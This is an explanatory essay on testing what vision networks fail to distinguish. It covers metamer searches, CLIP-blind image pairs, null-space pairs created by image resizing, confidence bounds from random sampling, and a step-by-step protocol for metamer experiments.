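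In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) test whether the activations for an image and for its rotated copy determine each other. They tried this on all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. A filter that responds to edges in one direction scored 1 for a half turn and 0.195 for a quarter turn. The half turn only reverses the sign of the filter's output. A score below 1 rules out equivariance, but they do not treat a perfect score as proof of it. Any injective stage gets a perfect score for rotation, even one with random weights, because its activations identify the image and therefore its rotated copy.

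A direct test can also use a model's answers. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether vision-language models, which take both images and text, can recognise that an image and its copy have the same content, and can also identify whether the copy is rotated, rescaled or unchanged. A model that had lost all information about rotation could do the first task but not the second.

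### Invariances that nobody has named

These direct tests all start with a change that the experimenter has chosen. A network that passes tests for rotation, position and size may also be invariant to something that nobody thought to vary. A metamer search doesn't require the experimenter to choose the change in advance, but its results can be hard to describe. For example, an image of coloured noise that matches a picture of a cat differs from it in almost every respect, and the match doesn't show which of those differences would affect the network's response on their own.

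Tausani and colleagues' search for images far from a reference illustrates both points. In an adversarially trained ResNet50, they found images that were further from the reference, pixel by pixel, than rotated, shifted or rescaled copies, but that changed the chosen unit's activation much less than the most extreme of those copies did. A direct test using only rotation, shifting and rescaling would have missed much of what the unit tolerates.

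Tausani and colleagues describe the images as differing from the reference mainly in brightness and contrast, in texture and colour, or in viewpoint, depending on the stage at which the search maximised the difference. They call these labels approximate because the changes were too complex to describe easily. To check for differences without relying on verbal labels, they trained a simple classifier to identify the stage from the images. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time for the adversarially trained network and almost always for a standard one, compared with a third of the time for guessing.

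The two kinds of test work best in sequence. If many metamers seem to differ from their references in texture, the experimenter can vary texture alone in new images and measure the effect.

### What passing and failing mean

Passing the recognition test of Feather and colleagues is weak evidence. As they point out, even a network that copies its input passes, although copying doesn't explain how people recognise objects. A pass is stronger evidence if the network also does the task well and its metamers look different from their references. Feather and colleagues suggest adding a classical same-or-different test, which would separate metamers that people recognise despite obvious differences from those that just look like their references.

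If a model fails the test, its representation isn't enough to explain people's behaviour, but the brain may still have that representation. There is considerable evidence that people use a sound's statistics averaged over time, yet a model based on such statistics produces speech metamers that people can't understand. Similarly, a model eye with only L cones would accept countless colour matches that people reject, even though people have L cones.

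Approximate matches and uneven sampling remain limits too, mainly for comparisons between networks.

### Does it matter if the network never meets such an input?

Late-stage metamers often look like noise, and a camera is unlikely to produce them. One could therefore object that a network's behaviour on them is irrelevant, just as a bridge's behaviour under impossible loads is irrelevant to drivers.

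For someone who wants to know how often a network will misread ordinary photographs, this is a good objection. A metamer from a gradient search says nothing about that rate. (It may still matter if somebody could feed the network images made to mislead it.)

The objection is much weaker if the network is meant to be a model of human perception. People don't come across these images in daily life either, but when they are shown one, they see noise. A model of how people recognise cats should predict that, but this one predicts that they will see a cat. A defender could restrict the model to natural images, much as the three-cone account of colour applies only when there is enough light for the cones. That is reasonable if the restriction is part of the claim from the start, but the model still has to pass tests on natural images.

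### Natural images that a network nearly merges

One way to restrict the test is to search a collection of real photographs for pairs that a network represents alike. Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, did this for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which summarises each image in a single embedding. They looked for pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, and called these *CLIP-blind pairs*.

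They then wrote questions about the visible differences for 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Most multimodal models of the time did worse than guessing, which would get both questions about a pair right a quarter of the time. Those models are now old, but the pairs are still a useful example of naturally occurring near-metamers.

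These pairs are not very close matches. Two embeddings of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 32 per cent of that length apart, well outside the 10 per cent tolerance that Huang and colleagues used. The search also deliberately selected unusual pairs, so it shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

Where CLIP merges these images is a separate question. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with language models that use CLIP's image encoder with its weights unchanged. On the blind pairs, CLIP matched both images to the right captions 14 per cent of the time, while three such models scored between 31 and 50 per cent. On a test of whether one object was to the left or right of another, CLIP scored 1.9 per cent and LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.2 per cent.

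CLIP uses a single summary of the image, while these language models receive 576 lists of numbers, one for each patch. Li, Koh and Du trained one version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary alone and another, in the same way, on the patches. The first scored 8.7 per cent on the left-or-right test and the second scored 68.9 per cent. So the encoder had preserved the difference at an earlier stage, and "CLIP can't see which way the dog is facing" is too strong. Even the summary may contain more information than CLIP's scores suggest. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) notes that comparing embeddings by similarity mainly reveals linear information, while a language model can also use information stored in other ways.

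Later work has used the same pairs to measure improvement. In *un²CLIP* (2025), fine-tuned versions of CLIP had the best average score of the methods compared. But the paper explains that the pairs were chosen to be hard for the original CLIP. A new version could separate all of them and still confuse other pairs, so a fair test needs a new search for pairs that the new version confuses.

*Same Space or Not* (2026) used sets of four views of a scene, one of which contradicts the others, for instance because two objects have changed places. People found the contradictory view 97 per cent of the time. Picking the view whose embedding was least like the rest gave the right answer at most 21.7 per cent of the time for any of 17 image encoders, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This doesn't prove that the encoders lost the information about the contradiction, because a change of camera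 angle may alter an embedding more than a misplaced object does.

### Exact matches with different right answers

Cakiroglu and colleagues avoid the problem of near matches by studying the step before the network. Most vision-language systems first shrink an image to a standard size. If this step averages neighbouring pixels in pairs, a flat grey area with values (120, 120) and a stripe with values (100, 140) both become 120. The difference, (−20, 20), is in the null space of the shrinking step, so it corresponds to a metameric black.

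The researchers hid visible patterns in this null space to make pairs of images for which the same question has opposite correct answers. The model received identical numbers for both images in a pair, so its accuracy averaged over the two is exactly one half, and further reasoning can't improve it. In all 18 pairs that they tested on models, the two images got the same scores. In 18 control pairs, whose differences lay outside the null space, the scores always differed.

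When Cakiroglu and colleagues calculated patterns with ordinary decimals and rounded them to whole pixel values, none of the 72 attempts gave an exact match, and about 1 per cent of the output values differed. They got exact matches by using the same whole-number arithmetic as the software. Their method could produce matching pairs for 17 of the 20 image-processing set-ups they examined, and they proved that it could not for the other three. Because the images were constructed, the results don't show how often a real photograph loses a decisive detail in this way.

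### What 300 successes can rule out

To estimate how often a network fails, an experimenter needs random samples. Suppose a direct test rotates 300 photographs and the activations stay within the tolerance every time. If the true failure rate is p and the photographs are independent draws, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

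so the experimenter can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This means that if the rate were any higher, a run of 300 successes would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of draws, so a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. With one failure in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the photographs came from. If they all show daylight scenes, it doesn't apply to scenes at night. It also holds only if the tests are independent. Thirty rotations of each of ten photographs make 300 tests, but if the result depends mainly on the photograph, there are effectively only ten independent draws, and the bound is about 26 per cent.

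Random sampling cannot rule out rare failures. If one photograph in a million causes a failure, 300 random draws will miss it more than 99.9 per cent of the time, while a search guided by the network's gradients might find one quickly. But if that search finds nothing, it gives no comparable bound on the failure rate, because its results are not random draws from the set of metamers.

### A protocol for a metamer test

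*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that research on explaining networks relies too much on striking pictures and too little on falsifiable hypotheses. The criticism also applies to metamers, because they make striking pictures. The following protocol combines the paper's advice with the checks used in metamer studies, using a classifier of animal photographs as the example.

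1. Hypothesis: Write down the claim, the inputs it covers, and the result that would refute it. For example, "if an image nearly matches a photograph of an animal at this stage, people will name the same animal in both". One clear exception refutes this.
2. Stage: Choose a point that all the information passes through, and don't extend the conclusion to earlier stages. The blind pairs show how much an earlier stage can preserve.
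3. Tolerance: Fix the distance measure and the largest acceptable difference before looking at any metamers. The scale that Ono and colleagues used, on which 1 is the typical gap between unrelated images, makes the choice easier to interpret. Calculate that gap from images that play no other part in the experiment. Then test whether differences within the tolerance affect the network's output.
4. Sampler: To look for an exception, use a gradient search, and start from noise if the claim covers all images. To estimate a rate, draw at random from a stated collection. Use a different photograph for each metamer, report the searches that failed to find a match, and choose any illustrations at random. Morcos and Leavitt warn that hand-picked examples can exaggerate an effect.
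5. Control: Include the original photographs, to confirm that people can do the task, and pairs of unrelated photographs, which should not match. Repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. Morcos and Leavitt describe a test of popular heat maps, meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on, in which many maps hardly changed when the network's weights were replaced with random ones. If metamers of the random network look just as strange, the strangeness is not evidence about what training taught the network.
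6. Judge: Ask people who have not seen the originals to name the animal, and decide in advance what counts as a failure. For instance, a metamer might fail if fewer than 5 out of 20 people name the right animal, provided that at least 15 out of another 20 do so for the photograph. If the question is "same or different?" instead, some trials should repeat the original, as in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding*, because otherwise someone who always answers "same" would appear to have found nothing but metamers.
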